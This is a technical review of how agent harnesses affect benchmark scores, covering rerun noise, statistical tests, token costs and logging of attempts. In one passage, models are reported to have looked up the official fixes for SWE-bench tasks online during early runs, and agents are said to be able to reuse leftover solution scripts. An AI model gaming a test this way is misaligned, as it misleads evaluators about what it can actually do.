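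Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4 to 13 points for the three strongest models. Results on the harder questions didn't fit the prediction, with gaps of 20 points for Haiku, 10 for Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. In a statistical test, the effect of the harness differed between models regardless of how Starace handled failed attempts.

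The size of the gaps is much less certain. A software fault ended some of the Claude models' attempts, mainly in the two harnesses with a planning step, and the figures above count those attempts as wrong. Excluding them doubles Opus's gap on the harder questions to 28 points, the study's headline figure, but cuts its gap on the easier ones from 13 points to 3. Excluding them is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability, but it could favour the planning harnesses if the fault occurred more often on long, difficult attempts.

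The two harnesses with a planning step also had different tools from the ReAct loop, with a web search tool and a text editor instead of a web browser. Opus's 28-point gain over the loop could therefore come from better search results as much as from planning. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the original plan. A harness that asks for a written plan may help most when reasoning is off, because the plan can replace some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have done.

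## How can a harness effect be told from chance?

An agent rarely gets the same score twice, even when nobody changes the model, the harness or the tasks. A score gap between two harnesses is therefore evidence of a harness effect only if it is larger than the gaps between reruns of a single harness. Many harness comparisons include just one run of each agent, so they can't show how large those gaps are.

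### Why an unchanged agent scores differently each time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each one at random from the likely candidates. A different pick early in an attempt can lead to a different command, which returns different output, and the model then works from a different history for the rest of the attempt.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The model's first 93 tokens were identical in both runs. It then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory,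 read more of the code and solved the task.

Both runs used temperature 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. Some randomness remains because tiny rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together, and they can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. For one agent, two attempts at the same task typically diverged at token 56 with temperature 0, compared with token 5 at the normal setting. With temperature 0, its scores still varied just as much from run to run, and the average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

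Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve setups ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total. Within each setup, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

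These figures don't apply to every agent. Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails add no noise, so an agent that solves nearly everything will vary less than these agents, whose average scores were between 16% and 64%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore warns against treating 2.2 to 6.0 points as universal, and recommends measuring the variation in one's own setup first.

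### Comparing two runs task by task

When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other, give evidence about which harness is better. McNemar's test calculates how often coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did, the same calculation as for Qwen's gains and losses on GPQA-Diamond.

Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The model passed 372 tasks in Claude Code and 364 in mini-SWE-agent. The results differed on 14 tasks, of which 11 passed only in Claude Code and three only in mini-SWE-agent. Fourteen fair coin tosses give a split at least this uneven 5.7% of the time, so the 2-point lead just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Comparing the two totals as if they came from separate sets of tasks would be much less sensitive,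 because the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points instead of 1.0.

The flip rate also determines how small a difference a comparison can detect. If a share f of n tasks flips, the standard error of the difference is about √(f/n). A difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For a test to find it four times in five, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

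smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(f / n)

With a flip rate of 13%, this is about 5 points for 445 tasks and 15 points for 45 tasks. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2 points for 447 tasks with a flip rate of 14%, so the approximation works well at that size.

It breaks down for 45 tasks. If only 13% of the tasks flip, the scores can't differ by more than 13 points, let alone 15. The test also needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance, and 45 tasks produce only about six in total. Liu and Han calculate that a difference of 12.9 points would be found only half the time, and that no difference, however large, would be found as often as four times in five. These limits apply only if the flip rate stays at 14%. A harness that ruined most attempts would cause far more flips and would be obvious even on 45 tasks.

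Detecting small differences takes many attempts. With k runs per harness, the formula becomes 2.8 × √(f / nk), so halving the detectable difference takes four times as many attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, each agent needs nine runs to detect a 2-point difference reliably and 36 runs to detect a 1-point difference, or 36,000 attempts in total for two agents at 36 runs each.

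### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han judged harness effects by comparing them with reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one harness. They divided SWE-bench Verified into 45 hard tasks, which annotators had expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and 447 others, two of which they couldn't score. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the others. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the official fix in 71% of their attempts.

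The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each agent passed. Cells with several numbers list repeated runs, and "of 43" or "of 44" marks a run that lost attempts to technical faults.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
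| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |

No harness is consistently ahead. Averaged over the seven models, the three harnesses are within 1.5 points of one another, and the 95% intervals rule out an average difference of more than 5 points. A single run can be misleading. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses passed 24 tasks each in the second.

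#### What the flip rates show

On the hard tasks, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, as did changing the harness while keeping the same model. Changing the model flipped 26%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had fewer flips on the larger set, but the rates were again similar for reruns (6–8%) and harness swaps (7–8%). Liu and Han also compared which source files the agents edited. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two attempts at the same task scored 0.80 after a rerun, 0.79 after a harness swap and 0.74 after a change of model.

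Equal flip rates don't prove that the harnesses are equally good. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on 26 out of 100 tasks and always gets the same result on the rest. A rerun will flip 13 tasks on average. Switching to a harness that raises the chance on those 26 tasks to 70% will also flip 13 on average, but the score will rise by about 5 points. The flip rates show that changing the harness doesn't reshuffle the results the way changing the model does, but a moderate improvement can leave them unchanged.

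Liu and Han therefore also checked whether one harness repeatedly beats another on the same tasks. They used the two Qwen models, which had two runs in every harness on the hard tasks. In 12 cases, exactly one harness in a pair solved the task in each run. It was the same harness both times in five of these cases and a different one in the other seven. This is what chance would produce, but with only 12 cases the test could easily miss a real pattern.

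#### How large could the differences be?

The larger task set gives better evidence about the size of any effect. The table shows the score differences on that set, in points, with 90% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the first harness in the heading scored higher.

| Model | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code − OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
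| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. This is much stronger evidence that the difference is small than a test with no significant result, since a test on too few tasks would also show none. But 5 points is a lot in this field. Liu and Han cite a vendor that advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code, and most of these intervals include an effect of that size. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

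The four comparisons in which the difference could exceed 5 points all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trails by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because it doesn't continue responses that reach the output limit. Each harness had only one main run with this model on the larger set. But OpenCode also trailed by 6 to 7 points in a separate run without its search program, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

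With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Rerun noise is unlikely to explain this lead, since OpenCode passed 27 tasks in each run and mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. But on the larger set, OpenCode led by less than 2 points with the same model. OpenCode may suit this model on long, difficult repairs, or these 45 tasks may happen to favor it.

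The runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set also show how one run can produce a false alarm. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a significant difference even after correcting for three pairwise comparisons (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant after the same correction (p = 0.16). There may still be a small real difference, but someone who saw only the second run would have reported a gap about twice as large as the one over both runs.

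Liu and Han got similar results on two other kinds of task, again with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### How much of the 7.8 ratio could be chance?

Rerun noise also matters for the 7.8 ratio of harness variance to model variance that Zhang and colleagues found. The model variance averaged only 2.37 squared points, and even three equally good models would have scored slightly differently by chance.

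Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how large this chance variance would be, but their figures allow a rough estimate:

- The median standard deviation between reruns was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so on the 100 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used it would be 1.5 × √5 ≈ 3.4 points.
- Each of their scores is the average of two runs, which reduces the noise to 3.4 / √2 ≈ 2.4 points, or a variance of about 5.6 squared points.
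- Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance of three scores by dividing by three, which on average gives two thirds of the true variance. Chance alone would therefore produce about 5.6 × 2/3 ≈ 3.8 squared points.

This is more than the 2.37 they attribute to the models. The estimate assumes that runs are independent and that these models vary as much as the median agent in the rerun study. With Liu and Han's flip rate of 13%, the estimate would be 2.2 squared points, and with the 7% they found for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it would be 1.2. So it's plausible that half or more of the apparent variance between models is noise.

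The run-level scores that Zhang and colleagues publish don't support this. The two runs differed by one point in six of the nine combinations of model and harness, and were equal in the other three. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points instead of 3.4, and a chance variance of only about 0.1. On this evidence, nearly all of the 2.37 is not due to chance.

But these runs agree surprisingly well. At a flip rate of 13%, the chance that all nine pairs would be within one point is about 1 in 25,000. Even at 4.4%, the rate Liu and Han found for Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks, it is about 1 in 250. Scores do sometimes agree more closely than the flip rate would predict. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs on 300 tasks all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, although about 12% of the tasks flipped between any two runs. The runs may also have been chosen from a larger set, which could make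 them agree more closely than new ones would. Zhang and colleagues mention "selected final artifacts" in their cost accounting, though this may just mean the last completed runs. A few reruns would show whether new runs agree as closely.

The harness effect is real whichever noise estimate is right. The full harness beat the minimal one by an average of 10 points across the three models, and even with the largest noise estimate, the standard error of that difference is only about 2 points. But noise does make the ratio between the harness and model variances unreliable. If chance contributed 3.8 squared points, subtracting it from both variances would leave 14.7 for the harnesses and nothing for the models, so there would be no meaningful ratio.

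### When more tasks don't help

More tasks make a comparison of two particular agents more precise, but they can't show whether the result would hold for other models or harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each kind of extra testing helps. Its main data are 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks.

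They split the variation in results into several parts. Some models are better overall (variance σ²_M). Some do especially well on particular tasks (σ²_MT) or in particular harnesses (σ²_MH). The remainder, σ²_e, includes rerun noise. For a ranking of models based on T tasks and H harnesses,

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/T + σ²_MH/H + σ²_e/(T × H))

A reliability near 1 means that the ranking would stay much the same with new tasks and harnesses of the same kind. Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains T but not σ²_MH/H, which only adding harnesses can reduce.

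The table shows the estimated reliability on five of the benchmarks, with the current tasks and with an unlimited number of similar ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Current reliability | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
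| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

On GAIA, even an unlimited number of tasks would add less than 0.01. The limit of 0.325 with two harnesses implies that σ²_MH is about four times σ²_M. By the same formula, ten harnesses would raise the limit to about 0.71.

By contrast, the current number of tasks is enough to rank complete agents instead of models. The reliability of that ranking is between 0.935 and 0.994 on all nine benchmarks, because an advantage in a particular harness then counts as part of the agent's ability.

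The exact values for models are uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models ran in both harnesses. The leaderboard also typically pairs a general harness with one built for the benchmark, which probably makes σ²_MH larger than it would be among finished products of the same kind.

That choice of harnesses may also explain an apparent conflict between Hardy and colleagues and Liu and Han. Hardy and colleagues found that which tasks an agent solves probably depends more on the harness than on the model, whereas Liu and Han found that changing the model flips about twice as many results as changing the harness. Hardy and colleagues compared a harness built for web research with a general one, and the two have very different strengths. Liu and Han compared Claude Code with OpenCode, which give the model similar tools.

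The same reasoning applies to claims about harnesses. More tasks with Qwen3.8-27B would give a more precise estimate of how far OpenCode trails with that model, but only testing more models would show whether it trails with others. For a general ranking of models, using several benchmarks also helps. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

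Repeated attempts are most useful when there are few suitable tasks. Ten runs on each of 45 hard tasks reduce rerun noise about as much as one run on each of 450 similar tasks, but they provide no information about other tasks. As an extreme example, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each agent on a single task to measure how much the finished work varied. Repeats are also the only way to separate rerun noise from a harness's real advantage on a particular task. The leaderboard has almost no repeated attempts, so Hardy and colleagues had to leave the two combined in σ²_e.

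## What does a harness cost in tokens, money and time?

Two harnesses can solve about the same number of tasks but cost very different amounts to run. Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input (the text the model reads) and output (the text it writes). Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the harness resends the conversation at every step, so nearly all the tokens in a long attempt are input.

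### Where the input comes from

Liu and Han trace the differences in input to the preamble, the history that the harness keeps, and the number of steps. The preamble, which consists of the system prompt and tool descriptions, takes up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The model has to read both the preamble and the kept history at every step.

If an attempt takes n steps, the preamble has P tokens and each step adds g tokens to the history, then

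total input ≈ nP + g × n(n − 1)/2

Doubling the number of steps doubles the total tokens from the preamble but roughly quadruples those from the history. A harness with a tiny preamble can therefore use the most tokens if the model takes more steps in it. This happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The last three columns show the formula's results for Liu and Han's averages, in millions of tokens per attempt.

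| Harness | Steps | Tokens added per step | Preamble | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 104 | 1,308 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 141 | 1,037 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| OpenCode | 88 | 1,116 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

These totals are rough because they are based on an average attempt and leave out compaction, but mini-SWE-agent also ranks highest in Liu and Han's token counts. It uses about 1.6 million fewer tokens than Claude Code on the preamble but 3.2 million more on history.

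With GLM-5.3-Flash on the same tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took a similar number of steps (88 and 80), so the difference came from the input per step, which averaged about 75,000 tokens in Claude Code and 46,000 in mini-SWE-agent. Individual tool results were about the same size in both. Claude Code's input was larger because of its preamble and because it apparently keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history. Liu and Han inferred that it keeps this reasoning because they could not otherwise reproduce the token counts.

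### From tokens to money

When a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for that part. Nearly all of an agent's input qualifies for this discount, but its size varies by vendor. For cached input, the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price and DeepSeek charges 3.3%. Resending a 100,000-token history therefore costs as much as 28,700 new tokens with GLM-5.3-Flash and 3,300 with DeepSeek.

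Liu and Han also priced each model's tokens at the other vendor's rates. The harnesses stayed in the same order by cost, but the gaps between them changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about 5% less in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent at DeepSeek's prices, and would have cost about 21% less at the other vendor's prices.

The table shows the average cost of an attempt. The figures for GLM-5.3-Flash, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are averages over two runs. Prices are in Chinese yuan, except those for Claude Opus 5.5, which are in US dollars.

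| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hardest | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hardest | 2.64 | 3.67 | 2.02 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hardest | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
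| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hardest | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

How the harnesses compare on cost depends on the model, and each is the most expensive with at least one. OpenCode costs the least with three of the five models and the most with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

The gap was widest with GLM-5.3-Flash, where Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code solved 41 tasks in 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36. The average cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code's average understates the cost of the five additional tasks it solved, which was about 25 yuan each, and the five-task difference could be due to chance.

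A harness's default settings also affect its cost. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, which does not turn on extended reasoning by default. An attempt cost $0.73, compared with $1.51 to $1.83 in the current release, and the model passed 34 of the 45 tasks instead of 35 or 36. They also cite a study in which token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases of one harness without a significant gain in score.

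### How real is the 40-fold difference?

Vats and Golev calculated how many tokens an agent used per task solved, including tokens from failed attempts in the total.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though their pass rates differed by at most 8 points. The number of turns doesn't explain the difference in tokens, since Goose averaged 18 to 25 turns and OpenCode 22 to 27. OpenCode had about two turns per task in which it neither edited a file nor ran a new command, but these are too few to explain it either.

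The Goose figures are suspiciously low. With Qwen, they come to about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 in OpenCode. Even mini-SWE-agent's preamble is longer than 750 tokens, and Goose also puts a list of the project's files into the prompt. Its counter probably leaves out most of the text it resends, or covers only part of each attempt. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible cause of the gap but consider the ratio sound because Goose reports a total. The ratio would still be unreliable if that total counts something different.

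For OpenHands and OpenCode, the counts include prompts, outputs and cached tokens. Their totals differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax, which is in line with other studies. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three of their harnesses. When harnesses differ widely in token use, a factor of two to four is therefore a safer expectation than a factor of 40.

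### Tokens per correct answer

An agent that writes less can still cost more if it is also wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues account for this with

output tokens per correct answer = output tokens per attempt / accuracy

where the tokens include everything written in failed attempts. On 587 questions from HLE-Verifiable, Gemma wrote 0.6% fewer tokens per attempt in OpenCode than in Direct mode, but gave 140 correct answers instead of 164. The cost of a correct answer changed by a factor of

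(1 − 0.006) × 164 / 140 ≈ 1.16

or an increase of 16.5% before rounding. Since accuracy fell by 14.6% in relative terms (24 / 164), OpenCode would have had to write at least 14.6% less to break even.

The true difference in price is almost certainly larger, because this measure ignores input tokens. Direct mode sends a short prompt once, while OpenCode adds its preamble and resends it with every call. The measure also counts only the tokens used for a wrong answer, which is fine for a benchmark but an underestimate when somebody has to find and undo the mistake.

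### Spending on failures

The average length of a successful attempt can understate the tokens needed per correct answer, because it leaves out failed attempts. Gemma's correct attempts in OpenClaw on the same questions were shorter on average than those in Direct mode, yet it used 63.9% more output tokens per correct answer. Failed attempts accounted for 89.8% of its output tokens in OpenClaw, so an estimate based on the average length of successful attempts would be too low by a factor of almost ten.

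The longest tenth of the attempts, 59 in all, used 62.2% of the output and produced no correct answers. A length limit just below the shortest of these would have lost no correct answers in this run. It would have saved less than 62.2% of the output, because each attempt would still have used tokens up to the limit. But we can identify that limit only after seeing the results, and the right limit could differ for other questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any stopping rule for its effect on accuracy as well as tokens.

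Failed coding attempts also tend to be longer, though by much less. In the harness study by Dan and colleagues, the median failed attempt contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one with the same model and harness. Task difficulty must explain part of this difference, since hard tasks take longer and fail more often with any harness. Coding attempts that reach a limit can still pass. In the study's main evaluation, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's attempts hit the 50-minute limit, and 65 of them passed with the code written by then.

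### Time and tokens

An agent that writes fewer output tokens may still take longer. On AIME 26, Qwen wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens in OpenCode than in Direct mode but took 49.6% longer. With Gemma on GPQA-Diamond, ZeroClaw wrote more output tokens than Direct mode but took less time. Elapsed time includes running tools and waiting for the model's server, which add no output tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also compared times over 6,848 matched attempts per system. They calculated each statistic for each of nine combinations of model and benchmark, then averaged the results, shown here in seconds.

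| System | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 683 | 429 | 1,124 |
| OpenClaw | 577 | 265 | 1,635 |
| OpenCode | 531 | 217 | 1,450 |
| ZeroClaw | 513 | 259 | 1,190 |

A typical attempt was faster with a harness than with Direct, but the longest attempts were slower. A harness might therefore be preferable for someone waiting for a single answer, but not for someone waiting for a hundred attempts to finish. These times may not generalize to other runs, because the team did not fully match server load or the number of simultaneous attempts.

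Dan and colleagues found that, on coding tasks, GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time testing, building and checking code, depending on the harness. Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching. A faster model server would shorten only part of this time.

### Why equal limits don't mean equal computation

Zhou and colleagues limited the length of each response, which caps the whole attempt only in Direct mode, where there is just one response. Step limits can also leave out some of the work. Liu and Han capped the main conversation at 300 steps, but that cap did not count calls by subagents, which are helpers that the harness starts for part of the task.

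Equal time limits can also be unfair. When Liu and Han hosted models on their own servers, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long as in the other harnesses because of how its prompts interacted with the cache, so they generally gave Claude Code twice as much time with those models.

Limiting total output comes closer to equalizing computation, but it can turn a difference in verbosity into a large difference in score. Liu and Han rescored finished attempts by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, counting any attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure.

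| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median output tokens | 6,400 | 9,900 | 7,300 |
| Passed, no limit | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| Passed within the limit | 53.5% | 33.7% | 49.2% |

With the limit, mini-SWE-agent scores 20 points below Claude Code, although the two scored the same without it and cost within 4% of each other per attempt. An agent that knew its budget might have written less, so a real limit could have a smaller effect. A limit in money would be more relevant to a buyer than any of these, but the result would then change with the vendor's prices.

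### Harnesses and price-performance

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, makes the broadest claim about cost, using accuracy and cost figures for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the strongest cases, a harness specialised for the benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal two years of progress.

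The factor of 100 comes from comparing the best results at each price in one harness with the best in another. The two results can belong to different models, so a user who keeps the same model and changes the harness may not save that much. Changing the harness had mixed effects on individual models. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised harness made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, switching harness helped some models and made others less accurate, more expensive or both.

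They also asked whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation in accuracy at a given price. They converted each accuracy a to log(a / (1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and predicted it from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. These two factors explained about 52% of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

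The method favours harnesses. Most specialised harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each one's effect to that benchmark alone, while each model gets a single effect across all benchmarks. Controlling for cost also removes part of the difference between models, because stronger models usually cost more per token. The finding therefore concerns value for money in this dataset and doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model for accuracy.

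Gundlach and colleagues call the post a first pass, in which Claude Opus did the analysis under their guidance. They point out that most comparisons use the same general harness as the baseline, and a weaker baseline would have made every alternative look better. Some specialised harnesses may also fit their benchmark's tasks too closely for the savings to carry over to other work.

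## What should be logged, and why do open agents allow fuller logs?

Several findings so far depended on saved logs. Zhou and colleagues could test a stricter answer extractor because they had kept every output, and Liu and Han found OpenCode's cut-off responses by looking at individual attempts. Other questions remain open for lack of data, such as why Goose's token counts look far too low. Only a record of its individual model calls would show what its counter leaves out.

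### One record per attempt

AlphaDiana writes a record for every attempt. For attempt j at task i, Zhou and colleagues define the record as

ρᵢⱼ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, ŷᵢⱼ, sᵢⱼ, τᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)

where x is the task, y the reference answer, ŷ the agent's answer, s the score and τ the trajectory. The last part, z, holds metadata such as versions, settings, token counts and the reason the attempt ended. The software adds each record to the end of a file and never overwrites an earlier one.

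Here is a simplified, invented record, with a question that each field helps to answer later.

| Field | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Algebra problem 12 | Did both harnesses attempt the same problem? |
| Sample | 3 of 4 | Which attempts belong in Avg@4? |
| Reference | 113 | Was the answer key right? |
| Prediction | 131 | Would a different scorer accept this answer? |
| Score | 0 | How often does the agent succeed? |
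| Execution status | Completed | Did the agent answer wrongly, or did it crash? |
| Trajectory | 9 turns, with every prompt, output, action and result | Where did the attempt go wrong? |
| Model and server | Qwen3.5-27B on the team's own server | Did both agents use the same model, served in the same way? |
| Harness | OpenCode v1.3.2 | Could an update explain the difference? |
| Resources | 18,400 output tokens, 310 seconds | What did the attempt cost? |
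| Finish reason | Final answer | Did the attempt hit a limit? |

The log should store the prediction in its own field because scores can change. If someone corrects the answer key, an evaluator can rescore the saved predictions without running the agent again. For a software repair, the saved prediction must include the edited files as well as the agent's closing message.

Logs should also keep a history of corrected scores. According to *Log Files* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its evaluation framework, Inspect, has a function that keeps the original score next to the new one and records who made the change and why.

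*AI Harness Engineering* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) also recommends recording any human help, since an attempt is not fully the agent's own work if a person told the agent which file to open. It also recommends recording a diagnosis of each failure, such as missing context or a faulty tool. A diagnosis is a judgement that later readers may dispute, so it is best stored apart from the raw events.

### Failures and retries

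Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. It gets 60 right and 25 wrong, 10 crash, and in the last 5 the agent answers but the scorer fails. The success rate is 60% of all attempts, or 71% of those with a score (60 / 85). Fixing the scorer could raise the first figure to as much as 65%. A log that gave the other 40 attempts a zero would hide which were wrong answers, which were crashes and which were scorer failures.

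AlphaDiana stores the score separately from the execution status, and its reports include failed and unscored attempts. Readers can then choose which attempts to include in the denominator, which matters because studies differ on whether to count crashes.

Retries can also distort the score. If the evaluator reruns the 10 crashed attempts and 7 succeed, the log has 110 records for 100 attempts. AlphaDiana gives each retry the same task and sample number as the original, and its reports use the latest record for each combination of task and sample number, so the score is 67% (67 / 100) rather than 61% (67 / 110).

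Whether those 7 points should count depends on why the agent crashed. A retry is fair if the model's server went down. If the agent's own program used up all the memory, the retry gives it a second chance that it wouldn't get with a real user, and a harness that crashes often would benefit most. The file still contains the original records, so anyone can calculate the score without retries.

When Inspect retries an interrupted run, it creates a new log file and reuses the results of completed attempts, matching them by task number. If the tasks have no fixed numbers and someone has shuffled them, a result could be attached to the wrong task. UK AISI warns that Inspect detects this only when the evaluator used Inspect's own shuffling function.

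### Keeping attempts apart

An agent may leave files behind, such as a script that computes the answer. If the next attempt at the same problem starts in the same folder, the agent can find the script and copy the result. Avg@4 would then partly measure how well the agent finds its old work.

AlphaDiana's isolated mode gives each concurrent attempt its own execution environment and resets it before reuse. Under strict isolation, the run stops if this setup fails, which is better than continuing in environments that may contain old solutions.

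Sometimes the evaluator wants to study reuse, as in the memory experiments on AIME 26. AlphaDiana controls files and memory separately, so the team could delete the working files and conversation histories after each attempt and keep only the notes.

Attempts that write to the same memory have to run one after another. Otherwise, the notes available to each would depend on which others finished first, and nobody could repeat the experiment. AlphaDiana also turns off automatic retries for these attempts, because a failed attempt may already have saved a wrong solution, and a retry would then start from different notes. An evaluator could allow retries by copying the memory before each attempt and restoring it after a failure.

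Shared memory also reduces the amount of independent evidence. When Qwen kept notes from earlier problems, Zhou and colleagues made four separate runs, each starting with an empty memory. The 30 attempts within a run depend on one another, so the 120 attempts in total are closer to four independent observations than to 120. All four runs used the same order of problems, so the experiment didn't test whether another order would have changed the result.

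### What open agents add

An evaluator can keep a copy of an open model's weights and run exactly the same model a year later. The company behind a closed model can change or withdraw it, and the evaluator can log only the name the model had at the time.

Open harness code has a similar advantage. Zhou and colleagues used OpenClaw 2026.3.7, OpenCode v1.3.2 and ZeroClaw v0.6.9, and a reader can look up how each version builds its prompts. Evaluators can often pin the version of a closed harness too, but they can't read its code. Liu and Han pinned a year-old release of Claude Code, for example, but had to infer from token counts how it treats earlier reasoning.

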